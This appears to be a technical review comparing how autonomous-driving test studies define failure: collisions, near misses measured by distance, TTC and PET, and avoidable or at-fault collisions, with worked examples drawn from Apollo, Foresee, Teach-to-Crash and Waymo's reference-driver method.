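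Liang and colleagues place 20 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians around the ego vehicle in CARLA. They choose the starting positions with Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD), which moves a group of candidate positions towards those a trained model rates as hazardous, while pushing the candidates apart so that they don't all produce the same kind of failure. During the run, a second program steers the other road users. Depending on the map and the steering method, Apollo committed a violation in 18% to 30% of runs, and Autoware, another open-source driving system, in 22% to 37%.

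These percentages count a car that hits a cyclist the same as a car that waits too long, so they are not collision rates. They also depend on which violations are possible on each map. The Apollo versions of two of the four maps have no traffic lights, so Apollo could not run a red light there. To compare their tool with another, TARGET, Liang and colleagues counted only collisions, lane departures and standstills, which both tools cover. Otherwise, one tool may have a higher violation count only because it checks for more kinds of violation.

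Some of their example runs also fit the list badly. In one, a vehicle pushes into Apollo's lane, and Apollo steers slightly to the right, crossing a solid line. The run counts as a violation even though the manoeuvre was meant to prevent a crash. In another, Apollo is waiting at a red light while two pedestrians cross. The light turns green, one pedestrian continues diagonally across the road, and Apollo accelerates towards them. Liang and colleagues call this "a highly dangerous situation", but it matches none of the four definitions. Even a collision with the pedestrian would not match the first definition as written, since it mentions only vehicles. The researchers apply it more broadly, however, as their examples of violations include collisions with cyclists.

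### Finding the faulty part

Critics of collision counts object that engineers cannot tell from a collision what to repair. Liang and colleagues note that Autoware may fail to detect stationary or slow vehicles and then drive into them. In one of their Apollo runs, a cyclist suddenly moves into the car's lane, and the car brakes sharply but still hits the cyclist. Only the Autoware failure clearly shows a need for a better detector.

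Wang and colleagues measured how often this problem occurs. They ran two existing collision-finding tools, AVFuzzer and BehAVExplor, on Pylot for six hours each and checked which modules had made errors shortly before each crash. They could trace 51 of AVFuzzer's 98 collisions to a single module, but only 75 of BehAVExplor's 265. In most of the other cases, several modules had made errors. Perception alone was responsible for nine of the AVFuzzer collisions and six of the BehAVExplor ones.

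Their solution keeps the collision as the failure and adds a separate check for each module:

- **Perception:** how well do the detected boxes match the true ones?
- **Prediction:** how far is the predicted path from the path the object really took? The program first shifts the real path by the perception error, so that prediction doesn't get the blame for it.
- **Planning:** does the planned path run into any object at the position that the earlier modules gave for it?
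- **Control:** how far does the car's movement differ from the plan?

MoDitector attributes a collision to a module only if that module alone exceeded its error tolerance in the last moments before the crash. By steering its search towards such cases, it found about 217 collisions with a single faulty module, compared with 79 for the best existing method.

This answers the objection for systems whose modules testers can inspect, but it also brings detection back into the evaluation. The perception check's published formula averages over the detected objects, so a pedestrian the detector misses completely may add nothing to the error. Testers worried about missed pedestrians would have to average over all objects actually present.

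With an end-to-end model, engineers can sometimes replace one part and see whether the driving improves. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) applies this to UniAD, a model that crashed in two thirds of the scenarios in a photorealistic simulator called HUGSIM. It was unclear whether its perception or its planner caused the crashes. The researchers connected 16 textbook planners to UniAD's perception, and nine of them drove better than UniAD's own planner. All of them received the same detections, so at least part of the problem must lie in UniAD's planner. The method depends on UniAD's list of detected objects, so it doesn't work for models that don't produce one.

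### Whether generated collisions are realistic

A second objection is that a search may produce crashes that would hardly ever happen on a road. *Synthetic vs. Real* (Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi, 2025) compared 1,049 generated collisions with 282 real ones on five attributes that both sources record: weather, lighting, road surface, road condition and type of collision. The generated collisions came from DeepScenario, a public collection of simulated runs in which Apollo drives on a map of San Francisco. The real ones came from reports that companies testing automated vehicles must file with the California Department of Motor Vehicles. Of 603 reports, the researchers dropped 67 that were hard to read and 254 in which a human was driving.

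| Share of collisions | Generated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| In rain | 49.2% | 5.0% |
| In the dark, with street lights | 49.6% | 32.6% |
| Rear-end | 41.4% | 63.5% |
| Sideswipe | 34.6% | 17.4% |
| With a pedestrian | 10.1% | 0.4% |

The differences are large, but some follow directly from how DeepScenario was built. It uses only sunny and rainy weather, equally often, so about half of its collisions happen in rain. The real figures are also biased, because nobody outside the companies knows how often they test in rain or near pedestrians. The 0.4% for pedestrians represents a single collision.

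Song and colleagues then compared individual collisions on the five attributes. The generated set contains only 24 different combinations, and the real set contains 40. Seventeen of the 24 generated combinations also occur in the real set, and the other seven are no further from their nearest real match than some real collisions are from each other. This is weak evidence of realism because the attributes are coarse. Two rear-end crashes on a dry, undamaged road in clear daylight count as identical even if the speeds and manoeuvres differ.

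The comparison also showed that later users of the data cannot confirm some recorded collisions. DeepScenario stores positions only every half second, and in 122 of its collisions the researchers found no overlap between the ego vehicle and any other vehicle at the stored moments. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, two cars get 5 metres closer between records, so the simulator can register contact that the stored positions do not show.

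For finding faults, the shares in the table matter less than whether the other road users behave plausibly in a given run. A crash in the rain can expose a real defect even if the collection contains ten times too much rain. Liang and colleagues asked 30 experienced drivers to rate the paths of the surrounding vehicles in 12 videos. The median rating was neutral or better for every video, which is a modest result. One driver wrote "I don't think this would happen in the real world" after a video in which two other cars collide while changing lanes.

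Even when the simulated traffic is plausible, the software may behave differently on a real road, with real sensors and tyres. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the difference between simulation and reality. Most try to reduce it, but only 61 report more than one kind of measurement, such as sensor quality together with driving behaviour or safety outcomes. The reviewers caution that making one part of a simulation more realistic does not show that its test results would hold on the road.

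Lambertenghi and colleagues describe two ways a verdict can be wrong. A simulator may show failures that would not happen in reality, which wastes engineers' time, but they can discover the error when they try to reproduce the crash with a real vehicle. A simulator may also miss real failures. These are harder to discover under a collision rule, because engineers have no reason to re-examine a run that ends without contact.

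## The view that close calls count: near misses measured by distance and time

A car that misses a pedestrian by 20 centimetres passes a test that counts only collisions. Researchers who count near misses would fail that run, or at least review it.

### Why a run without contact can matter

Collisions are rare even in tests that look for them. Naziri and Stocco (2025) report in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* that DriveFuzz, an established search tool, needed about 19 minutes to find each violation, and that AVFuzzer, another, needed about 20 runs to find each failure. A tester who keeps only AVFuzzer's failures discards about 19 of every 20 runs, some of which may have come very close to a crash.

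The difference between a near miss and a collision can be a fraction of a second. If a pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second clears the side of a car by 30 centimetres, the car would have hit them had they set off a little over 0.2 seconds later. If the software behaves the same way in both cases, it seems arbitrary to fail it only for the collision.

Search-based testing can also target near misses. *Performance Comparison of Two Search-Based Testing Strategies for ADAS System Validation* describes a search that counts both crashes and near-crashes as critical and stops once the smallest time to collision (TTC) reaches a preset value. A genetic algorithm reached that value in fewer runs than random testing or simulated annealing, another optimisation method.

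### Traffic conflicts

Road engineers had the same problem long before anyone tested driving software. Even at a busy junction, it may take several years of crash records to tell how dangerous it is. Davis, Hourdos and Xiong, in *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions*, trace the usual remedy to Perkins and Harris, who in 1968 used "traffic conflicts" as a substitute for crashes. An international association of researchers later proposed defining a conflict as a situation in which road users approach each other so closely in space and time that "there is a risk of collision if their movements remain unchanged". Under this definition, whether an encounter counts as a conflict depends on what would have happened if nobody had reacted.

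In a typical encounter, time to collision (TTC) falls to a minimum, then rises again once somebody brakes or swerves. Hayward (1972), in *Near-miss determination through use of a scale of danger*, used this minimum to measure how close the encounter came to a crash. Swedish researchers instead used the TTC at the moment evasive action began, and called a conflict serious if it was below 1.5 seconds. They made early estimates on the order of one crash per 100,000 serious conflicts.

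The Dutch researcher Güttinger defined a serious pedestrian conflict as a sudden reaction to avoid a collision at a distance of about one metre or less. The PeVi study's near-miss rule uses the same one-metre distance but does not require a sudden reaction.

Early observers watched for conflicts from the roadside. Later, U.S. Department of Transportation researchers worked with four makers of traffic simulators to develop software that finds conflicts in the recorded paths of simulated vehicles.

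### Three measures that can disagree

Two of the common measures are the smallest distance and the smallest TTC in a run:

d_min = min over t of d(t) and TTC_min = min over t of TTC(t).

*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) uses a version of time to collision (TTC) that works for turning and crossing traffic. At each time step, the program draws a line from every corner of one vehicle's outline in the direction of the relative velocity and checks where it meets the other vehicle's outline, then repeats this with the vehicles' roles reversed. The TTC is the shortest distance from a corner to the other outline along these lines, divided by the relative speed. If no line meets the other outline, the TTC is infinite.

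Post-encroachment time (PET) uses no prediction. Traffic researchers usually cite Allen, Shin and Cooper (1978), in *Analysis of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions*, for it. It is the time between one road user leaving the place where their paths cross and the other arriving there:

PET = t_arrival of the second − t_departure of the first.

In a hypothetical example, a pedestrian, treated as a point, crosses at 1.5 metres per second in front of a car travelling at 15 metres per second. In the first run, neither reacts, and the pedestrian leaves the car's path 0.8 seconds before the car arrives. In the second, the car brakes at 3 metres per second squared and stops 0.9 metres short of the pedestrian. It then waits, and reaches the crossing line 3 seconds after the pedestrian has left its path.

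| Measure | Neither reacts | The car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum distance | 1.2 m | 0.9 m |
| Minimum TTC | Infinite | 0.8 s |
| PET | 0.8 s | 3 s |

The second run looks worse by distance and TTC, but the first looks worse by PET. *A Real-time Evaluation Framework for Pedestrian's Potential Risk at Non-Signalized Intersections* (2024) cites a classification in which a PET below 5 seconds is a conflict and a PET below 1.2 seconds is a dangerous one. On that scale, only the first run is dangerous. PET seems the better measure here because only timing kept the pedestrian safe in the first run. It would be a poor measure of risk if a car braked violently at the last moment and then waited.

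### How close is too close

Studies don't share a common TTC threshold for near misses. *AgentDrive* (2026), a set of computer-generated driving scenarios, labels a run a near miss if the TTC to the vehicle ahead falls below 1 second, and unsafe if it falls below 0.5 seconds. PeVi's testers used 0.5 seconds for a near miss. A run with a minimum TTC of 0.8 seconds is therefore a near miss under AgentDrive's rule, but counts as one under PeVi's only if the distance is also small.

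Thresholds for distance vary even more. *PRISM* (2026), a study of a system that monitors risk in traffic, sets its threshold at 5 metres. In Argoverse 2, a collection of recorded drives, the distance fell below this threshold in 73 of the 394 scenarios (18.5%) with pedestrians, cyclists or other vulnerable road users. It is hard to believe that nearly a fifth of these scenarios almost ended in an accident. On another collection, nuScenes, the system also checked whether the parties were on a collision course, and it confirmed a near miss in only one scene, at 2.4 metres. In another scene, a car passed a pedestrian at 3.1 metres, but the system did not confirm a near miss.

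### A track test measured from the centre of the car

A distance also depends on which points testers measure between. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested Apollo in a simulator and then in a real car on a closed track in California. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and walked on. The researchers varied how long the pedestrian waited before setting off (7 to 15 seconds), how far they walked before hesitating (4 to 7 metres), and how long they hesitated (1 to 3 seconds).

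A run was safe if the distance the simulator measured between the centre of the car and the centre of the pedestrian stayed above 2.5 metres. The car's centre is 2.1 metres from its front bumper and 0.95 metres from its side, so the rule required a gap of more than 0.4 metres in front of the bumper or 1.55 metres beside the door, less half the pedestrian's width.

Of 1,294 simulated runs, 2% broke the rule. Fremont and colleagues chose seven tests for the track: two that were unsafe in simulation, three that were safe but close to unsafe ones, and two that were clearly safe. They ran them 23 times with a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform. Five of the eight runs of the unsafe tests broke the rule, as did one of the 15 runs of the other tests. They then divided the six violations into a collision, near-collisions identified by eye, and runs with a wider margin.

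They needed this extra step because the centre distance does not rank the runs by danger. The smallest distance was 2.06 metres in the collision, but 1.58 and 1.94 metres in two runs without contact. Any threshold that flags the collision therefore also flags those two runs.

Time to collision (TTC) was no more reliable than distance, since the collision had a minimum TTC of 2.1 seconds, the highest of the six violations. Fremont and colleagues calculated TTC by dividing the distance between the centres of the car and the pedestrian by their relative speed, and the car had been inching forward while the pedestrian hesitated. The recorded distance was still 2 metres at the moment of contact, so a car moving at about 1 metre per second would have a TTC of roughly 2 seconds. Measuring from surface to surface, as the researchers planned to do in future, would have reduced both the distance and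 the TTC to zero.

The same test could also produce very different distances from one run to the next. In one test, the smallest distance was 5.85 metres in simulation but 1.94 metres on the track. In five runs of another, it ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. Some of this variation came from the equipment, since someone had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out.

The recordings also showed why the six runs went wrong. Before the collision, Apollo had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, the planner caused the problem by switching between giving way and overtaking. A near-miss count groups all six together, although only one involved a detection failure.

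### Searching around near misses

Naziri and Stocco avoid a fixed clearance in their definition. For them, a near miss is a point in a run at which a small change would have led to a failure. Their tool, Foresee, looks for such points in runs that ended without a collision:

1. It finds the vehicles that came within 10 metres of the ego vehicle and the pedestrians that came within 50 metres.
2. It checks whose path crossed that of the ego vehicle. For the others, it slightly changes the ego vehicle's speed and turning rate and checks whether the new path comes within 2 metres of them.
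3. It ranks these moments by risk and cuts a clip of 6 or 10 seconds around the top one, two or four.
4. It runs four variants of each clip, in which the nearest road user has a different steering angle or is a different model, such as a faster car.

The researchers tested two driving systems, InterFuser and Transfuser, in the CARLA simulator. They started with 120 routes and removed those on which each system already failed, leaving 103 for InterFuser and 111 for Transfuser. Using up to four 10-second clips per route, Foresee found an average of 122 collisions in 1,811 short runs, or 6.7%. Clips from randomly chosen moments produced 53 collisions, or 2.9%, so the moments Foresee selected were more than twice as likely to lead to a collision.

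Naziri and Stocco also report a much higher failure rate of 34% for InterFuser. This is the number of collisions divided by the number of clips, and each clip had four chances to produce a collision.

An exhaustive search, run to see how much Foresee misses, cut a clip around every second of the InterFuser routes. It found 233 collisions, compared with 94 for Foresee, but only 3.5 per hour of simulation, compared with 14.6. Foresee also found 31 failures for InterFuser and 17 for Transfuser on routes where DriveFuzz had found none and which a collision rule would have counted as passed.

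Selecting road users by closeness alone produced fewer collisions per clip than ranking them by risk. When the program took every road user within the radius in order of appearance, InterFuser had 30 collisions from 335 clips, compared with 93 from 274 with the risk ranking. Transfuser had slightly more collisions with the simpler method, 34 instead of 28, but from more than twice as many clips. Neither comparison tests a ranking from nearest to farthest, which might have done better.

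A classifier was then trained to predict which encounters would turn into failures from the minimum time to collision (TTC), distance and relative speed. Depending on the type of scenario, only 12% to 41% of the encounters it flagged became failures. Some failures began from encounters with a TTC above 30 seconds, which is too high to count as a near miss under any of the usual thresholds.

The variants also change how the other road user behaves. If the nearest car suddenly steers into the ego vehicle, the collision may provide little evidence about the software.

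### When a close pass is normal

The main objection to counting near misses is that drivers often come close to each other on purpose and under full control. Suppose a car travelling at 14 metres per second (50 km/h) brakes gently at 2 metres per second squared and stops 2 metres behind a stationary vehicle. For constant braking at a rate a and a final gap s, the smallest TTC is

TTC_min = √(2s/a) = √(2 × 2 ÷ 2) ≈ 1.4 seconds.

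This TTC is below 1.5 seconds, which Liu and colleagues describe as the commonly used threshold for safety-critical conflicts. Yet the driver has only stopped at a red light. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) likewise notes that in real traffic, many encounters with a TTC below 1.5 seconds end safely.

The Swedish method avoids this mistake. When the car begins to brake, it is 51 metres from the stationary vehicle, so its TTC is 51 ÷ 14 = 3.6 seconds, well above the threshold. Johnsson and Laureshyn (2022), in *Identification of evasive action in traffic interactions and conflicts*, prefer this measure for a more basic reason. When evasive action starts, the encounter can still end with or without a collision, but the minimum TTC of a near miss is known only after the collision has been avoided. They consider it "quite shaky" to predict crashes from events that, by definition, did not end in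 one.

Most studies use the minimum anyway, because a program can find the lowest number in a list more easily than the moment a driver reacts. Johnsson and Laureshyn propose finding that moment by comparing each road user's path with the paths of road users who encountered nobody, and marking the time at which no similar path remains. In their calibration on filmed encounters between cars and cyclists, the results agreed well with the judgement of four experienced observers. The method fails when a road user is already reacting to somebody else, and serious conflicts are more common in those situations.

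Speed helps to separate controlled stops from emergencies as well. Davis and colleagues describe a Swedish refinement that divides TTC by closing speed. This is equivalent to asking how hard the car must brake to stop in time:

required deceleration = closing speed ÷ (2 × TTC).

In the gentle stop, the car has slowed to 2.8 metres per second when its TTC reaches 1.4 seconds, and must brake at only 1 metre per second squared. A car travelling at 15 metres per second with the same TTC must brake at about 5.3 metres per second squared.

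All these measures depend on how the program predicts movement. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) warns that measures based on constant motion can become unreliable once road users accelerate, steer or respond to each other. The PeVi tests largely avoid both problems because the car and pedestrian never react, so a near miss cannot be a controlled manoeuvre.

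### Whether near misses predict collisions

Early results were mixed. Davis and colleagues cite studies in which crashes rose with the number of conflicts, and others in which there was no relation or crashes even fell. They quote a formula by the traffic researcher Hauer that explains how this can happen:

expected crashes = number of conflicts × crash-to-conflict ratio.

A count of conflicts predicts crashes only if the ratio of crashes to conflicts is known and similar from place to place. This condition may not hold if a study mixes mild and serious conflicts.

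Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026), in *From Lagging to Leading*, compared police-reported crashes with hard braking recorded by cars using Google's navigation software on about 100,000 stretches of road in California and 65,500 in Virginia. Roads with more hard braking per mile had more crashes, even after the researchers allowed for road type, ramps and number of lanes. With natural logarithms, their coefficients mean that twice as much hard braking goes with about 17% more crashes in Virginia but only 1.4% more in California. The crash data covered several earlier years, while the braking data came from a single recent month. Hard braking also records only that someone reacted, so it doesn't measure how close a car came to a collision.

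The closest evidence for simulation comes from Liu and colleagues. They simulated five junctions with traffic lights in Leeds, using a driver model that had learned from more than 1,000 hours of recorded traffic. They then applied extreme value theory, which fits a curve to the rare low values of TTC and extends it to zero, where a crash occurs. For a threshold of u seconds, the estimated probability of reaching zero is

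R = (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ describes the spread of the values below the threshold and ξ the shape of the curve.

When the researchers fitted the curve separately to each of five simulated hours and averaged the results, their predictions fell within the 95% confidence interval of the real crash rate at all five junctions. When they pooled the five hours before fitting, the predictions did so at three junctions. Two rule-based driver models with standard settings gave no usable predictions.

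All five predictions fell within the intervals, but this is weak evidence that they are accurate. The junctions had between one and eight crashes each in three years, so the intervals are wide, and a guess of 1.5 crashes a year for every junction would also have fallen within all five. The predictions were closer than that guess on average, with an error of 0.61 crashes a year instead of 0.83, and they correctly put the most dangerous junction first.

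Simulated collisions matched reality much less closely than simulated near misses did. At one junction, the learned model produced the equivalent of 47,304 crashes a year, against 2.67 in reality. At three others it produced none. Liu and colleagues think this is because the model's training data contained many close encounters but hardly any crashes. This is a good argument for using near misses in simulations of ordinary traffic. The argument is weaker for search-based testing, where the curve would reflect the search as much as the traffic.

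Their study also covered only crashes between vehicles. *Trajectory-based real-time pedestrian crash prediction at intersections* (2025) reviews several studies that extend PET or TTC values to pedestrian crashes in the same way. *Simulating the Unseen* questions the method in general because it relies on assumptions about the shape of the curve that are hard to check. It describes such measures as reliable for ranking situations by danger, but not for estimating absolute risk.

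### Moving the threshold

A tester can check how much a result depends on the threshold by applying several to the same runs. The 23 track runs that Fremont and colleagues published make a small example:

| Run fails if | Failures | Is the collision among them? |
|---|---|---|
| Distance is below 2 m | 2 | No |
| Distance is below 2.5 m | 6 | Yes |
| Distance is below 3.5 m | 9 | Yes |
| Distance is below 5 m | 10 | Yes |
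| TTC is below 1 s | 2 | No |
| TTC is below 1.5 s | 6 | No |
| TTC is below 2.5 s | 7 | Yes |

The number of failures rises fivefold as the threshold increases from 2 to 5 metres, so a count of "six unsafe runs" means little without it. The study's main finding depends less on the threshold. At 2.5 metres, the tests that were unsafe in simulation failed in five of eight runs and the others in one of 15. At 5 metres, the figures are seven of eight and three of 15. The difference nearly disappears only at 2 metres, where each group had one failure.

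The check also reveals a fault that a single threshold could hide. With the middle thresholds of 2.5 metres and 1.5 seconds, the distance and TTC rules each fail six runs, but the TTC rule passes the only run in which the car hit the pedestrian. Correcting the measuring point would be more useful here than looking for a better threshold.

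## The view that only avoidable or at-fault collisions count

A program that searches for collisions can nearly always produce one by putting a pedestrian where no car could stop in time. A car travelling at 15 metres per second cannot stop for a pedestrian who steps out 10 metres ahead, even if it brakes at once at 8 metres per second squared. Since a perfect system would also have collided, the run is not evidence of a defect. Researchers who take this view don't count such collisions as failures. Some also exclude collisions that another road user caused.

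The number of collisions this removes can be large. In their 2025 critique of testing practice, Li and colleagues collected figures from studies that had worked out who was responsible for generated accidents:

| Origin of the accidents | Accidents | Not attributable to the ego vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| AVFuzzer | 192 | 151 (79%) |
| DriveFuzz | 31 | 10 (32%) |
| CARLA Leaderboard, a public driving benchmark | 104 | 25 (24%) |
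| Random starting positions, other vehicles at constant speed | 1,109 | 1,109 (100%) |

The last row makes sense because the other vehicles in those tests follow a fixed path at a fixed speed whatever the ego vehicle does, so they can drive into it. AVFuzzer steers the other vehicles in response to the ego vehicle, so it can make them cut in at the worst moment.

### Avoidable and at fault are different things

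These figures show who caused the accidents, but not whether the ego vehicle could have prevented them. Suppose another driver runs a red light and stops across the junction, 60 metres ahead of an ego vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second. The ego vehicle never brakes and hits the other car. The other driver caused the collision, but the ego vehicle had ample room to stop.

The ego vehicle can also cause a collision that it then cannot avoid. If it swings into the next lane 5 metres in front of a faster lorry, nothing it does afterwards will prevent the crash. A tester who looks only at the last second will class the collision as unavoidable and miss the lane change that caused it.

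Both runs expose faulty software, but counting only at-fault collisions excludes the first, and counting only avoidable ones may exclude the second.

### Calculating whether a collision was avoidable

Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, use a simple rule based on the space around the car. In their tool, one language model writes scenarios for the CARLA simulator and a more capable one gives it new directions when the search stops improving. Each scenario has the ego vehicle and two other vehicles on a wide road, with no pedestrians. After a collision, the program looks back over the last two seconds before contact. It labels the collision avoidable if, at any sampled moment, at least one of two conditions held:

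- there were at least 5 metres of free space to the side
- the clear distance ahead was greater than v²/(2a) + 1.5 metres, where v is the ego vehicle's speed and a is an assumed braking rate of 6.5 metres per second squared.

At 15 metres per second, the first term is 225 ÷ 13 = 17.3 metres, so the car needs more than 18.8 metres of clear road. Ghazal and colleagues chose the two-second window, the 5 metres, the braking rate and the margin themselves. They describe the label as weak evidence that a scenario exposes a flaw engineers could correct.

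They applied the rule to collisions from their own tool and two others: PAFOT, which uses a genetic algorithm, and ChatScene, which turns written descriptions into scenarios. CARLA's built-in autopilot drove the ego vehicle.

| Share of collisions labelled avoidable | Ego vehicle at 60 mph | Ego vehicle at 48 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Teach-to-Crash | 39.8% | 80.3% |
| PAFOT | 30.9% | 30.8% |
| ChatScene | 23.6% | 78.7% |

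When a learned driving model took over from the autopilot in the 60 mph set-up, the share for Teach-to-Crash rose to 84.1%.

The comparison between tools favours Teach-to-Crash. Its prompt instructs the language model to prefer avoidable collisions, and the model receives the label of each recent collision before it writes the next scenarios. PAFOT's search only rewards getting close to a crash, so the shares partly reflect what each tool was designed to find.

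### When the clock starts

The difference between the two speeds may be partly due to the two-second window. A car that approaches a stationary obstacle at constant speed v is 2v metres away from it two seconds before impact. At 48 mph (21.5 metres per second) that is 42.9 metres, more than the 36.9 the rule requires, so the car could have stopped. At 60 mph (26.8 metres per second) it is 53.6 metres, less than the 56.8 required, so the collision counts as unavoidable unless there was space to the side, even if the obstacle had been visible for a kilometre.

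The label changes at about 25 metres per second, or 91 km/h. Because the program looks back only two seconds, a slightly higher speed can change a collision's label from avoidable to unavoidable. Most vehicles in these tests were moving, so this calculation cannot explain the whole table, and PAFOT's share hardly changed with speed.

For a pedestrian who appears suddenly, the same two seconds are too long. In the example at the start of this section, the car brakes as soon as the pedestrian steps out and hits them 0.87 seconds later. Two seconds before contact, the car was 27 metres away, which is more than the required 18.8 metres. The collision therefore counts as avoidable under the rule, although at that moment the pedestrian was not yet on the road and the car had no reason to brake. If the distance were measured when the pedestrian stepped out, it would be 10 metres and the collision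 would count as unavoidable.

### Working out who was at fault

A fault rule needs no assumption about braking. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, present a benchmark for driving software that starts its scenarios from recorded traffic. Their rule follows nuPlan, an older benchmark, and depends mainly on how the two parties were moving at the moment of contact:

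1. If the ego vehicle is moving at less than 0.1 metres per second, it is not at fault.
2. If the other party is stationary, the ego vehicle drove into it and is at fault.
3. If the other party is within a 60-degree cone in front of the ego vehicle and the gap is closing at more than 0.5 metres per second, the ego vehicle is at fault.
4. If the contact comes from the side or from behind, the ego vehicle is at fault only if it was changing lanes. The program infers a lane change when the car overlaps at least two lanes and is drifting sideways by more than 0.3 metres.
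5. If the other party is a pedestrian or cyclist, the ego vehicle is always at fault.

A program can check all of this, but the result is not the same as fault in traffic law. If the ego vehicle runs a red light and a crossing car hits it in the side, the rule does not count the ego vehicle as at fault, because it was not changing lanes. The benchmark does not simulate traffic lights yet, so this mistake cannot occur there, but it would in a test that applied the rule at ordinary junctions. The opposite mistake happens when a car cuts in sharply and brakes. The ego vehicle then counts as at fault because it was closing in on something ahead.

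Under the fifth condition, the ego vehicle is at fault in every collision with a pedestrian, so for pedestrians the fault rule counts all collisions. This is harsh in a benchmark where pedestrians replay recorded movements and cannot react to the ego vehicle. If the ego vehicle drives more slowly than the recorded car did, a pedestrian may walk into its side, and the collision still counts as the ego vehicle's fault.

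Whether the ego vehicle is judged at fault affects the benchmark's published at-fault collision rate much more than its overall score. An at-fault collision reduces the score for that scenario to zero, but any collision ends the run, and a run that ends before the car reaches its goal also scores zero.

The at-fault collision rate excludes collisions that others caused, but it still depends on the surrounding traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues trained driving software by letting it practise with copies of itself. Its at-fault collision rate was close to zero among those copies and about ten times as high among vehicles that followed a standard rule-based traffic model.

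### Comparing the car with a reference driver

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, judges whether a collision was avoidable by simulating a human driver in the same situation. It described the method in two papers, first released in 2022 and published by the engineering society SAE in 2026. The simulated driver is sober and always watching the hazard. Waymo calls this model NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict", and acknowledges that no real driver is always this attentive.

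*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the test, which covers situations where another road user does something surprising and the car has to react urgently, such as when a pedestrian breaks out of a crowd into its path. The simulator runs each scenario with Waymo's software and with the reference driver. To pass, the software must have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than the reference driver in each group of similar scenarios, in all vehicle conflicts together, and in all conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists together.

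The comparison is by group because the software cannot be expected to beat the reference driver in every run. A human has to choose one manoeuvre, but the simulator gives the reference driver an unfair advantage by trying braking alone, braking while swerving left and braking while swerving right, then keeping the best outcome.

The reference driver's response time depends on how quickly the danger becomes apparent:

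response time = b + m × (T₂ − T₁).

T₁ is when the surprising behaviour begins, and T₂ is when evidence stops building up. Analysts mark both by hand, following written guidelines. Waymo estimated b and m from recordings of human drivers who had their eyes on the road. It uses a smaller b for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, so the reference driver reacts sooner and is harder to outperform.

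In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026), the reference driver starts braking after the response time and takes roughly 0.3 seconds to reach a maximum of 8.3 metres per second squared, considerably harder than the 6.5 that Ghazal and colleagues assume. For a car travelling at 15 metres per second with 16 metres of clear road, Ghazal and colleagues' formula gives "unavoidable" at 6.5, where the car needs 18.8 metres, but "avoidable" at 8.3, where it needs 15.1. Neither distance includes reaction time, and half a second would add 7.5 metres.

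Waymo does not have to remove unavoidable scenarios one by one, because if neither driver can avoid the collision, both get the same result and the comparison doesn't change. The same is true of scenarios that both handle easily. To make sure enough scenarios fall between these extremes, Kusano and colleagues vary the reference driver's response time and check whether its failure rate changes significantly in each group of scenarios. If it does not, they add scenarios to that group.

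The collision count excludes impacts that affect only the rear of the car and impacts that occur while the car is stationary, but the injury measure excludes neither.

### What the Waymo tests found

Before starting driverless service in San Francisco and an additional part of Phoenix, Waymo ran more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups. Of these, 48% involved pedestrians or cyclists. Kusano and colleagues report that the software met the criterion on both collisions and serious injuries, but they do not give the number of collisions for the software or the driver it was compared with, so readers cannot tell how wide the margin was.

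Scanlon and colleagues give figures for a much smaller set. They started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017 and had engineers reconstruct those with sufficient records. They then put Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers. In 39 of these simulations, the software had to respond to somebody else's mistake:

- in three, another vehicle hit it from behind, and the researchers excluded these as impossible to avoid
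- in 20, it avoided the collision without any urgent manoeuvre
- in 16, it had to brake or swerve hard.

The comparison with the reference driver covers the last 16 conflicts. Scanlon and colleagues found that Waymo's software avoided 12 collisions and the reference driver avoided 10. Compared with the original crashes, the software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and the reference driver by 84%. Both avoided every collision in the seven conflicts that involved pedestrians, cyclists or oncoming vehicles, so the whole difference came from the nine conflicts at intersections. A gap of two collisions could easily be due to chance.

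The four collisions that Waymo's software did not avoid are four failures under a plain collision count. Under the reference-driver rule, none of them counts against the software, because the reference driver also crashed in all four, with a higher risk of injury each time.

### A reference driver that starts from the same mistake

The reference driver takes over from Waymo's software only when the conflict begins, at the same speed and position. This isolates the emergency response, which is the purpose of the test. But if the software approaches a crossing too fast, the reference driver starts out too fast as well. Both may then crash, and the comparison will not show that a slower approach would have prevented the collision. Scanlon and colleagues say that their results do not measure how well the software stays out of conflicts.

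A change in the software can change the standard it has to meet. Kusano and colleagues describe a new release that braked earlier and harder for crossing pedestrians than the previous one, which had braked lightly and passed close by. Simulated collisions in that group of scenarios increased. Relative to the reference driver, however, the software had only one more collision than before, because the earlier braking also affected when the reference driver began to react. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and accepted it. That may well have been right, but a fixed standard would have made the increase in collisions harder to dismiss.

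The choice of driver model is also open to dispute. UN regulation uses such models to separate preventable from unpreventable situations, and Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, question how competent and careful the modelled drivers are. Scanlon and colleagues object to models with a fixed reaction time because people react at different speeds in different situations. Even a good human model may be too lenient for a machine, because a car with sensors on all sides might avoid a collision that an attentive person could not, and a test based on human ability would not require it to.

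### Which hard situations are worth testing

Li and colleagues want testers to consider avoidability before running a test. They rank one situation as more critical than another if its safe responses are only some of the responses that would be safe in the other. The most useful test is the hardest one that still leaves at least one safe response.

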